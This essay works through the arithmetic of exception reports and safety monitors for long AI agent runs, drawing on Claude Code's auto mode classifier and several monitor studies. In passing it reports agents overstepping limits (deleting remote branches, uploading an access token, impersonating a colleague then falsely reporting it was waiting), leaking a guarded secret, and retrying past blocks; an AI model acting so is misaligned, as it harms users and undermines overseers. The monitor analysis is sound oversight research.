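# The arithmetic of exception reporting for AI agents that take thousands of actions

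## What an exception report is and which numbers decide its length

An exception report lists only the cases that someone should look at and leaves the rest on file. Managers have used such reports for over a century, and people who delegate work to AI agents now have the same reason to want them. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. An action is one step it takes through a tool, such as running a shell command, editing a file or sending a message, and a run is all the actions it takes on one delegated task. The exception report for a long run lists the few actions that need a human's attention, and a log holds the rest.

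The length of an exception report depends on four numbers: how many actions the agent took, what fraction of them were noteworthy, how often the selecting mechanism flags a noteworthy action, and how often it flags an ordinary one. These numbers also determine how many entries belong in the report and how many noteworthy actions are missing from it. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from how hard they are to measure.

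Reports have to select which actions to show because agent runs have become too long for people to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing agent transcripts, examines one run in which an agent did machine-learning research and wrote it up as a manuscript. The lead agent made 554 tool calls, not counting those made by the 79 sub-agents it started. Together the agents generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Other agents work for days or weeks and make thousands of calls. If a reader spent only ten seconds on each action, an illustrative figure, five thousand actions would take almost fourteen hours.

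People spend less time than that. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or nearly so, and whose runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. Most said they needed between thirty minutes and three hours to make sense of a run, and all 12 still had trouble recovering what the agent had decided and why.

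Most agent work is much shorter than this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of about 45 seconds, and anyone can read what an agent did in that time. Exception reporting is for the longest runs, and their 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

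### Logs, summaries, approval prompts and exception reports

A full log omits nothing, so the reader has to do all the selecting. A summary is selective, but its purpose is to recount how the task went. Suh and colleagues describe a researcher who returns in the morning to a run with 46 experiments and 166 reports. Overnight, the agent had narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. The researcher can ask the agent for a summary or ask it questions, but questions help only if the researcher already knows what to ask about. An exception report would list the scoring threshold only if its reporting rule covered decisions of that kind.

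An approval prompt comes before an action instead of after it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A prompt can therefore prevent harm, which a report on finished actions cannot do, but the human has to be there and the agent has to wait. A false alarm halts the work if it is a prompt and takes up some of the reader's time and attention if it is a line in a report.

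The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, called the idea the "exception principle". He had seen managers swamped by "an ocean of letters and reports", initialling each one in the belief that this kept them in touch with the business. He proposed giving the manager condensed reports that covered every element of the business, after an assistant had gone over them and pointed out the exceptions to past averages or to the standards, the especially good ones as well as the bad. The manager still saw a summary of everything, and a person had already read all the condensed reports. An agent's exception report in the strict sense has neither safeguard, so the reader depends entirely on whatever picks out the exceptions.

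### One table and the rates that come from it

The flagging step takes the assistant's place and decides which actions enter the report. It can be a fixed rule ("list every deletion"), a classifier (a model that sorts actions into classes), or the agent itself. Each action it selects is a flag. A separate reporting rule defines which actions the human should hear about. An action that falls under this rule is a reportable event, and every other action is ordinary. A severe event is a reportable event whose harm is large or irreversible.

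The flagging step and the reporting rule can agree in two ways and disagree in two ways, so every action falls into one of four cells. The counts here are made up to keep the division easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are reportable, here 10 of 100, or 10%. One can compute a base rate for severe events in the same way.
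- Recall is the share of reportable events that the flagging step catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary actions that it flags by mistake, 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are reportable events, 8 of 17, or 47%.
- The flag rate is the share of all actions that it flags, rightly or wrongly, 17 of 100, or 17%.

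People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The false-positive rate, which developers who test classifiers usually publish, is the nine false flags divided by the 90 ordinary actions, or 10%. The share of flags that are false, which is what a reader of the report encounters, is the same nine divided by all 17 flags, or 53%.

For a real run nobody has this table. Filling it in would mean knowing of every action whether it was reportable, which takes exactly the reading that the report is there to save. What one can do is measure recall on a collection of known reportable events, measure the false-positive rate on a collection of ordinary actions, estimate the base rate by some other means, and rebuild the table from those. With N for the number of actions, b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the expected length of the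 report is

flags = N × (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The first term counts the real entries and the second counts the false ones. In the toy table, the report has 100 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 8 + 9 = 17 entries. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the flagging step, at least while the kind of work stays the same. Precision and the flag rate also depend on how rare the events are, so the same flagging step can produce a useful report in one workplace and a poor one in another.

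### Realistic rates from Claude Code's auto mode

We can take r and f from a published system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a setting in which a classifier approves the agent's actions instead of the user. Users had been accepting 93% of the approval prompts, and the main alternative was to turn all prompts off. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, adds that the setting was needed because nobody can start a large task and walk away when every file write and command brings up a prompt.

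The company's internal incident log includes examples of what the classifier is meant to stop. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent was trying to help but took an initiative the user had not intended.

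An action in auto mode can take one of three routes. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without examination, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. File edits inside the project directory also run without examination, since the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, starting sub-agents and file operations outside the project. A flagging step cannot catch an event it never examines, so N in the formula is the number of examined actions, and a damaging edit inside the project directory would count as neither a catch nor a miss.

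The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the first outputs yes. In it, the same model takes the same input and reasons before it decides. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file.

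Anthropic tested this pipeline on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data where it should not go (exfiltration).

| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

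Stage two checks only the actions that stage one flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch what stage one missed. The table's figures imply that the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

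Of the two columns that matter most here, the false-alarm rate is considerably more reliable than the miss rate. A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls means about 40 false alarms, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses, with an interval of 9% to 30%. Anthropic does not explain the 6.6% for stage one, which matches no whole number of misses, since three in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample excludes overeager actions that went unnoticed. I would not assume that a classifier finds those equally easy to catch.

 

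Anthropic also does not state whether the 10,000 calls included those that the first two routes allow without examination, so reading 0.4% as a rate per examined action is an interpretation.

The March results describe one version of the system. Anthropic's current documentation names a newer default model for the classifier, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes later tests of a hardened version. The March results are still convenient because they give both error rates for the same pipeline, each measured on real actions.

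Auto mode blocks actions and does not write reports. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The human gets a notification or, after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, a prompt. The nearest thing to an exception report is a "Recently blocked" list in the permissions menu, but it lists actions that were stopped, whereas an exception report lists things that happened. A developer who built a flagging step for reports might well tune it differently, since a false entry does less harm than a false block, and a reporting rule might cover events that nobody would want to block. The rates therefore show what a carefully built classifier achieved at a related task.

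### The running example

All the calculations that follow use one example with fixed inputs. The run and its events are illustrative, and the two error rates come from auto mode's full pipeline.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Examined actions in the run | 5,000 | illustrative |
| Reportable events per run, on average | 5 (base rate 0.1%) | illustrative |
| Severe events per run, on average | 0.05 (base rate 0.001%) | illustrative |
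| Recall | 83% | borrowed, 100% minus the 17% miss rate |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | borrowed |

The 0.05 means about one run in twenty contains a severe event. Severe events are among the reportable ones, so a hundred such runs would contain about 500 reportable events, five of them severe. These are averages, and a particular run may have two reportable events or nine. In a system like auto mode, reads and project edits skip the classifier, so a run with 5,000 examined actions has a log longer than 5,000 lines.

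The base rate of one reportable action in a thousand is the least certain input. It is a guess at the order of magnitude, and the rate in a real workplace could be much higher or lower. As a rough comparison, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API for the company's study of agent autonomy and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. But irreversible actions are not always the ones to report. An email to a customer cannot be unsent, but if the user asked for it there is nothing to report, while a reversible change to somebody else's files may belong in the report.

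The example also assumes, for now, that the flagging step catches 83% of severe events, the same share as for other reportable events. This may be wrong, because recall varies with the kind of event. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the exfiltration attempts and 17% of the overeager actions, and its recall is not necessarily higher for severe events.

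## Why most flags are false when the events are rare

In the running example, the flagging step examines 5,000 actions, of which five on average are reportable. At 83% recall, it catches an average of 4.15 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it also flags about 20 of the 4,995 ordinary actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | 4.15 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Ordinary actions | 19.98 | 4,975.02 | 4,995 |
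| Total | 24.13 | 4,975.87 | 5,000 |

The report has about 24 entries, of which about 4 are correct. That is a precision of 17% (4.15/24.13), so roughly five flags in six are false. The flagging step wrongly flags only one ordinary action in 250, but it examines 999 ordinary actions for every reportable one. The small error rate on ordinary actions therefore produces more flags than the high success rate on reportable ones.

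Severe events are rarer still, at 0.05 per run. With the same recall, a report contains on average 0.0415 flags on severe events, which is about one flag in 580. A reader would have to read the reports from 24 runs, on average, to find one such flag.

The general formula divides the real flags by all flags:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

If the base rate stays the same, precision does not depend on the number of actions, N, because N multiplies every count in the table and cancels. A run of 500 actions produces 2.4 flags on average and a run of 50,000 produces 241, about 200 of them false, but precision is 17% in both. A longer run therefore gives the reader more flags to check, each as likely to be correct as a flag from a shorter run.

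### The odds form

Odds separate the rarity of the events from the quality of the flagging step. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a base rate of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives

real flags / false flags = b / (1 − b) × r / f.

The first factor, the prior odds, is the ratio of reportable to ordinary actions before any flagging. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a reportable action is to be flagged than an ordinary one. For the full pipeline it is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999 by 208 gives only about 1 to 4.8, which is the same 17%. Most flags are false whenever ordinary actions outnumber reportable ones by more than the likelihood ratio.

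Stage one of the pipeline has a likelihood ratio of only 11, based on the 8.5% false-positive rate and 6.6% miss rate that Anthropic measured. Used alone, it would put about 425 false flags and 4.7 real ones into the same report, a precision of 1.1%. The next table repeats both calculations for base rates ten times higher and ten times lower. All three base rates are illustrative.

| Base rate | Reportable events in 5,000 actions | Full pipeline: flags | Full pipeline: precision | Stage one alone: flags | Stage one alone: precision |
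|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 61 | 68% | 467 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 24 | 17% | 429 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 425 | 0.1% |

Uncertainty about the base rate affects precision far more than statistical error in the measured rates does. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 0.5%, the full width of its confidence interval, lowers precision from 22% to 14%. If the true base rate were ten times lower than assumed, precision would be 2%, and if it were ten times higher, 68%. A reader could not detect the lower base rate from the length of the report, because a run with a tenth as many reportable events produces 20 entries instead of 24.

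### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents did. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's activity records and raises an alarm when they look like a break-in. Axelsson (1999) worked out how accurate such a system would have to be in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and extended the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

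His argument about intrusions has four premises:

- A small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users writes about 1,000,000 audit records a day.
- It experiences one or two attempted intrusions a day. Axelsson calculates with two.
- An intrusion affects about ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000.
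- One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and can respond to only a few, especially if half or more are false.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one ordinary event in 100,000. The officer gets two real alarms and one false one a day, a precision of about 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the detector instead raises a false alarm on one ordinary event in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

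Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. If a detector already catches 70% of intrusions, catching all of them would improve the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of only 1.4. The false-alarm rate, however, can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand, which improves the odds by the same factor. In the running example, perfect recall would raise precision from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%. For half the flags to be real at the present recall, the flagging step could wrongly flag only about one in 1,200 ordinary actions.

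This conclusion is about precision. A detector that misses nine intrusions in ten can still have excellent precision, so a low false-alarm rate is no evidence that a report is complete. The argument also depends heavily on the fourth premise. Axelsson had no experiments with security officers to support it and relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its signals are false.

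In 1999 he doubted that even detectors that look for predefined kinds of misuse could catch at least half the intrusions with only one false alarm in 100,000 events. A year later he compared this requirement with published tests. The detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates that were orders of magnitude too high. A few other systems came close to the target, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, though that test used simulated traffic.

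Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers write more records while intrusions do not increase at the same rate. For agents too, precision stays the same in longer runs only if reportable events increase in proportion to actions. If an agent takes ten times as many routine steps around the same few risky ones, the base rate falls by a factor of ten, and precision in the running example drops from 17% to 2%.

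### Why precision on a benchmark does not carry over

A benchmark for detectors needs enough bad cases to measure recall, so its builders include far more of them than an agent would produce at work. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, generated 1,165 transcripts in which an agent works through a series of requests. In half of them (582), the requests add up to something harmful. Precision on such a set depends on that share, which the builders chose, and so does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pramod and colleagues therefore leave out F1 and report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, reasoning that a deployer's capacity for review limits how many harmless transcripts a monitor may flag.

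The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose someone tests auto mode's two configurations on a set in which half the actions are reportable, and the error rates stay the same. The full pipeline would have a precision of 99.5% and an F1 of 0.91. Stage one alone would have a precision of 92% and an F1 of 0.93, so it would rank higher on F1. At the running example's base rate, the full pipeline has an F1 of 0.28 and stage one has 0.02.

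*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recalculates the precision of its own detector of failed agent runs for lower failure rates. In its test set, 144 of 165 runs were failures, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. At the same error rates, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. Published shares of false alarms need the same adjustment. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from agent safety monitors were false, and that share would be higher wherever unsafe runs are rarer than in its data.

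In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that contained both good and bad cases, 16% to 86% of cases were bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested several detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, its precision would be 0.004. AUROC does not change with the share of attacks, so it does not reflect the drop in precision.

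A benchmark's recall and false-positive rate can be combined with a realistic base rate to estimate precision, but only if the new cases are of the same kind as those in the benchmark. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states the principle without this condition, saying that the two error rates transfer from one pool of cases to another and precision does not. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Depending on the mix, its precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. Abbasi and colleagues also ran a ready-made monitor, AlignmentCheck, on two benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model. It falsely flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one and 31% on the other. At a 2% attack rate, those results give a precision of 0.32 and 0.05 respectively.

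The same uncertainty applies to the running example. Its 0.4% rate comes from the work of Anthropic's employees, and an agent that mostly handles deployments or old branches might be falsely flagged several times as often.

### When low precision is good enough

Low precision may do no harm. If a reader can dismiss a false flag quickly, 20 of them are a small price for four real ones. To test this objection, let C be the cost of checking one flag and L the loss that a check avoids when the flag is real. Checking a flag costs C and saves precision × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

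precision > C / L.

This ratio is the break-even precision. Weather forecasters have long used the same rule to decide whether to protect against hazards such as ice on a road, and *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Ångström in 1922. For intrusion detection, *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) combines error rates and costs into a single expected cost.

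Suppose that each check takes two minutes. The 24 flags in the running example then take 48 minutes, or about 12 minutes for each reportable event found. Checking them is worthwhile if finding such an event saves more than 12 minutes of work on average, a threshold that a sensible reporting rule should easily meet. A reader who cares only about severe events spends about 19 hours checking for each one found, which is still worthwhile if the alternative is losing a production database. So for a single run with this flagging step, the objection is largely right, and a precision of 17% is no reason to discard the report.

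It is much weaker as a defence of stage one, whose 429 flags would take over 14 hours to check, or about three hours per reportable event. Even that average is too generous, because a reader who already has the full pipeline's report gains only what the additional flags catch. Stage one adds 405 flags and catches 0.52 more reportable events, so only about one additional flag in 780 is real, and finding each additional event takes about 26 hours of checking. Average precision can therefore be above break-even even when many of the flags are not worth checking.

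L is also easy to overestimate, because a report on finished actions can help avoid only the harm that someone can still undo or contain. If an agent has sent private data to an outside server, someone who sees the flag the next morning may be able to change the passwords but can't take the data back. The loss avoided is then only a fraction of the loss suffered, which raises the break-even precision.

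The formula also assumes that the reader checks every flag. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q to the weather model, the probability that anyone acts on a warning. The expected saving per flag becomes q × (precision × L − C). If q is constant, the break-even precision doesn't change, but the report is worth less. But if false flags make the reader less willing to check the next one, q falls as they accumulate, and a false flag does more harm than the two minutes lost dismissing it.

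### When a false flag triggers an action

Some flags trigger an action automatically, and a false one can then do harm. If S is the loss the action prevents when the flag is real and H is the harm it does when the flag is false, acting on every flag is worthwhile when the ratio of real flags to false ones exceeds H / S. The break-even precision is therefore H / (H + S). In auto mode H is small, since Anthropic reports that a false block leads to one retry.

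*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied what happens when a monitor inserts a marker of doubt into a language model's reasoning. In one setting, the marker made Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abandon 13% of its correct derivations. The markers would improve the model's overall accuracy only if more than 56% of the monitor's flags pointed to real errors.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for robots. In its simulated tasks, a model controls a robot arm and a monitor raises an alarm if the attempt seems to be failing. An alarm stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts a new one. One of the monitors measures how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre.

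In one setting, which used the control model OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by reaching the 220-step limit. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133, so a correct alarm saved 87 steps. Those steps were worth about 0.09 in the study's units, where one reset counts as 1. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded lost about 1.24, which covers the reset and the new attempt, minus the steps left in the old one. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from almost 14 correct ones.

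The break-even false-alarm rate follows from the odds form. With p for the share of attempts that fail and d for the share of failures that the monitor catches, it is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × S / H,

which comes to 1.01%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. In terms of precision, about 66% of its alarms were correct, where about 93% would have been necessary. Following its alarms cost more than ignoring them all. With a second control model the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step could have afforded false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

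The study assumed the costs in these results. Varying the price of time tenfold did not change the comparison for the first setting, but the savings consist only of time. A failed attempt breaks nothing in the simulation, and a monitor that prevented real damage could be worth using even with more false alarms. The frequency of failures also matters. In a setting where 34% of attempts failed, a different monitor did lower the cost. When an alarm triggered a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a full reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but the study could not show that any monitor was better than none for either of the two main control models.

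These results are a reason not to connect an exception report's flags to automatic remedies. A precision of 17% is adequate when each flag leads only to a two-minute check. If each flag instead triggered an automatic rollback, the rollbacks in the running example would undo about five legitimate actions for every one that deserved it.

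## How run length multiplies flags

Precision stays the same as a run gets longer, but false flags accumulate with every action. Let n be the number of ordinary actions that the flagging step examines and f its false-positive rate. The expected number of false flags is

n × f,

and the chance that a run produces at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

To see where the formula for the chance comes from, take the opposite case. An ordinary action avoids a false flag with probability 1 − f. If errors on different actions are independent, all n actions avoid one with probability (1 − f)^n. At the 0.4% rate of the running example, the results are:

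| Ordinary actions | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 173 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 500 | 2 | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 20 | over 99.9999% |

If each action has a small, independent chance f of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag reaches one half after about 0.69/f actions. When f is 1%, for example, that chance is almost 100% after a thousand actions and can barely rise further, but the expected number of flags keeps growing in proportion to the length of the run.

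Which of the two numbers matters depends on what happens after a flag. If a reader checks every flag, the expected number determines how much work the reader has. If a single flag is enough to stop the agent or wake an engineer, the chance of at least one false flag determines how often that happens needlessly.

Suppose a team wants at most 5% of harmless 5,000-action runs to produce any false flag. Solving 1 − (1 − f)^5,000 = 0.05 gives a false-flag rate, f, of about one in 97,500 actions. That is 390 times lower than the measured 0.4%, and close to the one in 100,000 that Axelsson wanted from intrusion detectors. Demonstrating such a rate would take almost 300,000 ordinary actions without a false flag.

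### When flags come in clusters

The expected number of false flags is n × f whether or not the errors are independent, but the chance of at least one false flag can change a great deal with dependence. When nothing is known about the dependence, that chance is at least f and at most the smaller of 1 and n × f (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

The share of runs with at least one false flag is lowest when each run has either all of its actions falsely flagged or none. At a false-flag rate of 0.4% per action, one run in 250 would then have every action flagged. The share is highest when no run gets a second false flag before every run has its first. For runs of 100 actions, the limits are 0.4% and 40%, and the share is 33% if false flags are independent. For runs of 5,000 actions, the limits are 0.4% and 100%.

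A per-action flag rate of one in 100,000 keeps the chance of any flag in a 5,000-action run at or below 5%, however the flags cluster. If flags were independent, a rate of one in 97,500 would be enough. The two rates are so close that a team that doesn't know how its flags cluster loses very little by planning for the worst case.

Some clustering is likely. Auto mode's classifier judges every action in a session against the same user messages, so if it misreads what the user allowed, it may repeat the error. Some kinds of work also resemble misbehaviour more than others. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% in nine runs out of ten and 3.1% in the tenth, which still averages 0.4%. The chance of at least one false flag in 100 actions is then 18%, down from 33% with a uniform rate. In 5,000 actions the chance is still above 99%, but the average of 20 false flags per report now comes from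 nine reports with about five each and a tenth with about 155.

### An experiment with agents under pressure

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measures how false alarms on individual calls add up over a run. In its simulation, two AI agents share a workspace. One holds a secret, such as an access token, and has orders never to share it. The other asks for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in.

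The monitor is a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It scores each call (one request to the model, which ends in a reply or a tool call) before the model writes anything. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in separate control runs, where the other agent never asked for the secret. He then tested it on 89 new runs of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The agent leaked the secret in 38 of them and kept it in 51.

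The runs without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged in error, about 69% of runs of that length would contain at least one flag. Of the 51 runs without a leak, 30 (59%) did. Raghav attributes the lower share to flags clustering in the same runs.

The comparison is rough because it applies one median length to runs of different lengths, but other counts in the study also point to clustering. The probe flagged 77 calls in these 51 runs. If the flags had been scattered at random over runs of equal length, they would have appeared in about 40 runs instead of 30. The flag rate also varied with the secret the agent was guarding, from 1.9% of calls for a reserve price to 14.3% for an integration code. In the test's 19 control runs, 16 flags fell in 12 runs, which is about what chance would produce. Clustering may therefore depend on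 the kind of run, though 19 runs are too few to establish that.

A reduction from 69% to 59% does not help much if every flag stops the agent, so Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one harmless run in twenty would contain a flag.

| | Per-call threshold | Per-run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs with at least one flag | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Calls flagged in harmless runs | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
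| Leaking calls caught | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Leaking runs flagged by the time of the leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

The probe caught 82% of leaking calls at the looser threshold, but at the stricter one it gave a timely warning in only 26% of leaking runs. The stricter threshold lost about three quarters of the probe's catches, whether counted by call or by run. These figures are favourable because Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the same test runs, to show the trade-off. When he chose it using the probe's training runs instead, 29% of harmless test runs contained a flag, rather than the intended 5%. The 26% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3% to 58%.

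The size of the loss depends on how well a detector separates the two kinds of call, so it does not carry over to auto mode's classifier. Under a strict limit, some loss is hard to avoid, and some monitors catch nothing at all. This loss is unnecessary for an exception report whose flags lead only to a two-minute check. The report can keep the per-action threshold, although every long run will then produce some false flags.

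### What counts as one action

These formulas need a count of actions, and how to count them is partly a matter of convention. According to Anthropic, a chain of shell commands joined by "&&" counts as one action in auto mode. An agent that writes longer chains therefore has a smaller n, even if it does the same work.

The counting convention matters most for actions that affect many things. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. An agent can do this with one command or with a loop of 2,000 commands. If the operation counts as one action, it gets at most one line in the report, with a 17% chance of being left out. If it counts as 2,000 actions, the report can be expected to contain 1,660 lines about a single decision.

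Counting every command also distorts the rates. Adding the 2,000 kills to the running example would raise the base rate from 0.1% to 29% and precision from 17% to 99%, although the flagging step would be no better. If errors were independent, the chance of missing all 2,000 would be practically zero, but that estimate is far too optimistic because a classifier that wrongly labels the first kill as agreed to by the user will probably do the same with the rest. It makes more sense to count the operation once and include the number of pods affected in the entry.

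Retries raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent tries the same ordinary action twenty times because something keeps blocking it. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 7.7%. But the flagging step gets nearly the same input each time and tends to produce the same result, so the true chance is probably closer to 0.4%, with up to twenty flags when the error occurs. The reader needs one entry for all of them, and it should include the number of attempts, since an agent that keeps trying to get past a block may deserve attention for that alone.

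Retries also increase n. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. At a fixed false-positive rate, an agent that has to retry will therefore produce more false flags than one that succeeds on the first attempt.

If a reviewer's time is spent on whole tasks rather than single attempts, the false-alarm limit has to apply to all of a task's attempts together. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack the agent. One monitor, which read the visible history, had to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. It caught 5 of 14 harmful cases when each case was one attempt, and 2 of 38 when each case was ten attempts. These numbers are small, and changing the unit also changed which cases were in the test, so they do not precisely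 measure how retries affect detection. They do show that a detection rate measured on single attempts cannot be assumed to hold for a system that makes ten.

Harm can also arise from steps that look harmless one at a time. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

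A good flagging step might catch the renaming, since nobody had asked for it, but the message and the waiting would each look ordinary if judged separately. If every action in a run is ordinary on its own, no single action is reportable, and even perfect recall per action would leave the report empty. The flagging step then has to judge sequences of actions, as in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, where the requests are harmful only in combination.

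Auto mode does some of its judging on units larger than a single tool call. Its classifier sees the earlier tool calls when it judges the current one. When a sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews everything that sub-agent did and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem. The machine-learning run that Pilditch and colleagues examined used 79 sub-agents, so auto mode would have done 79 of these reviews. The 0.4% rate does not apply to them, because Anthropic measured it on single tool calls. If, for illustration, 5% of harmless histories triggered a warning, the run would produce about four false warnings. Judging larger units takes fewer judgements, but someone has to measure the error rates again for those units.

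### Auto mode's limits on denials

Auto mode has two limits on denials: three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes them as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user would not want. If there is no user interface for showing a prompt, reaching either limit ends the process.

A run of 5,000 actions would produce twenty false denials on average, enough to reach the limit. If errors are independent, about 53% of harmless runs of that length would reach it through false denials alone. Including the running example's four real flags raises this to about 83%. A run of 500 actions would average two false denials and would almost never reach the limit because of them. Twenty denials therefore suggest a persistent agent in a short session but are very little evidence of one in a long session. Someone who starts a long run in the evening may find in the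 morning that it hit the limit and stopped. A limit on denials per thousand actions would not have this problem.

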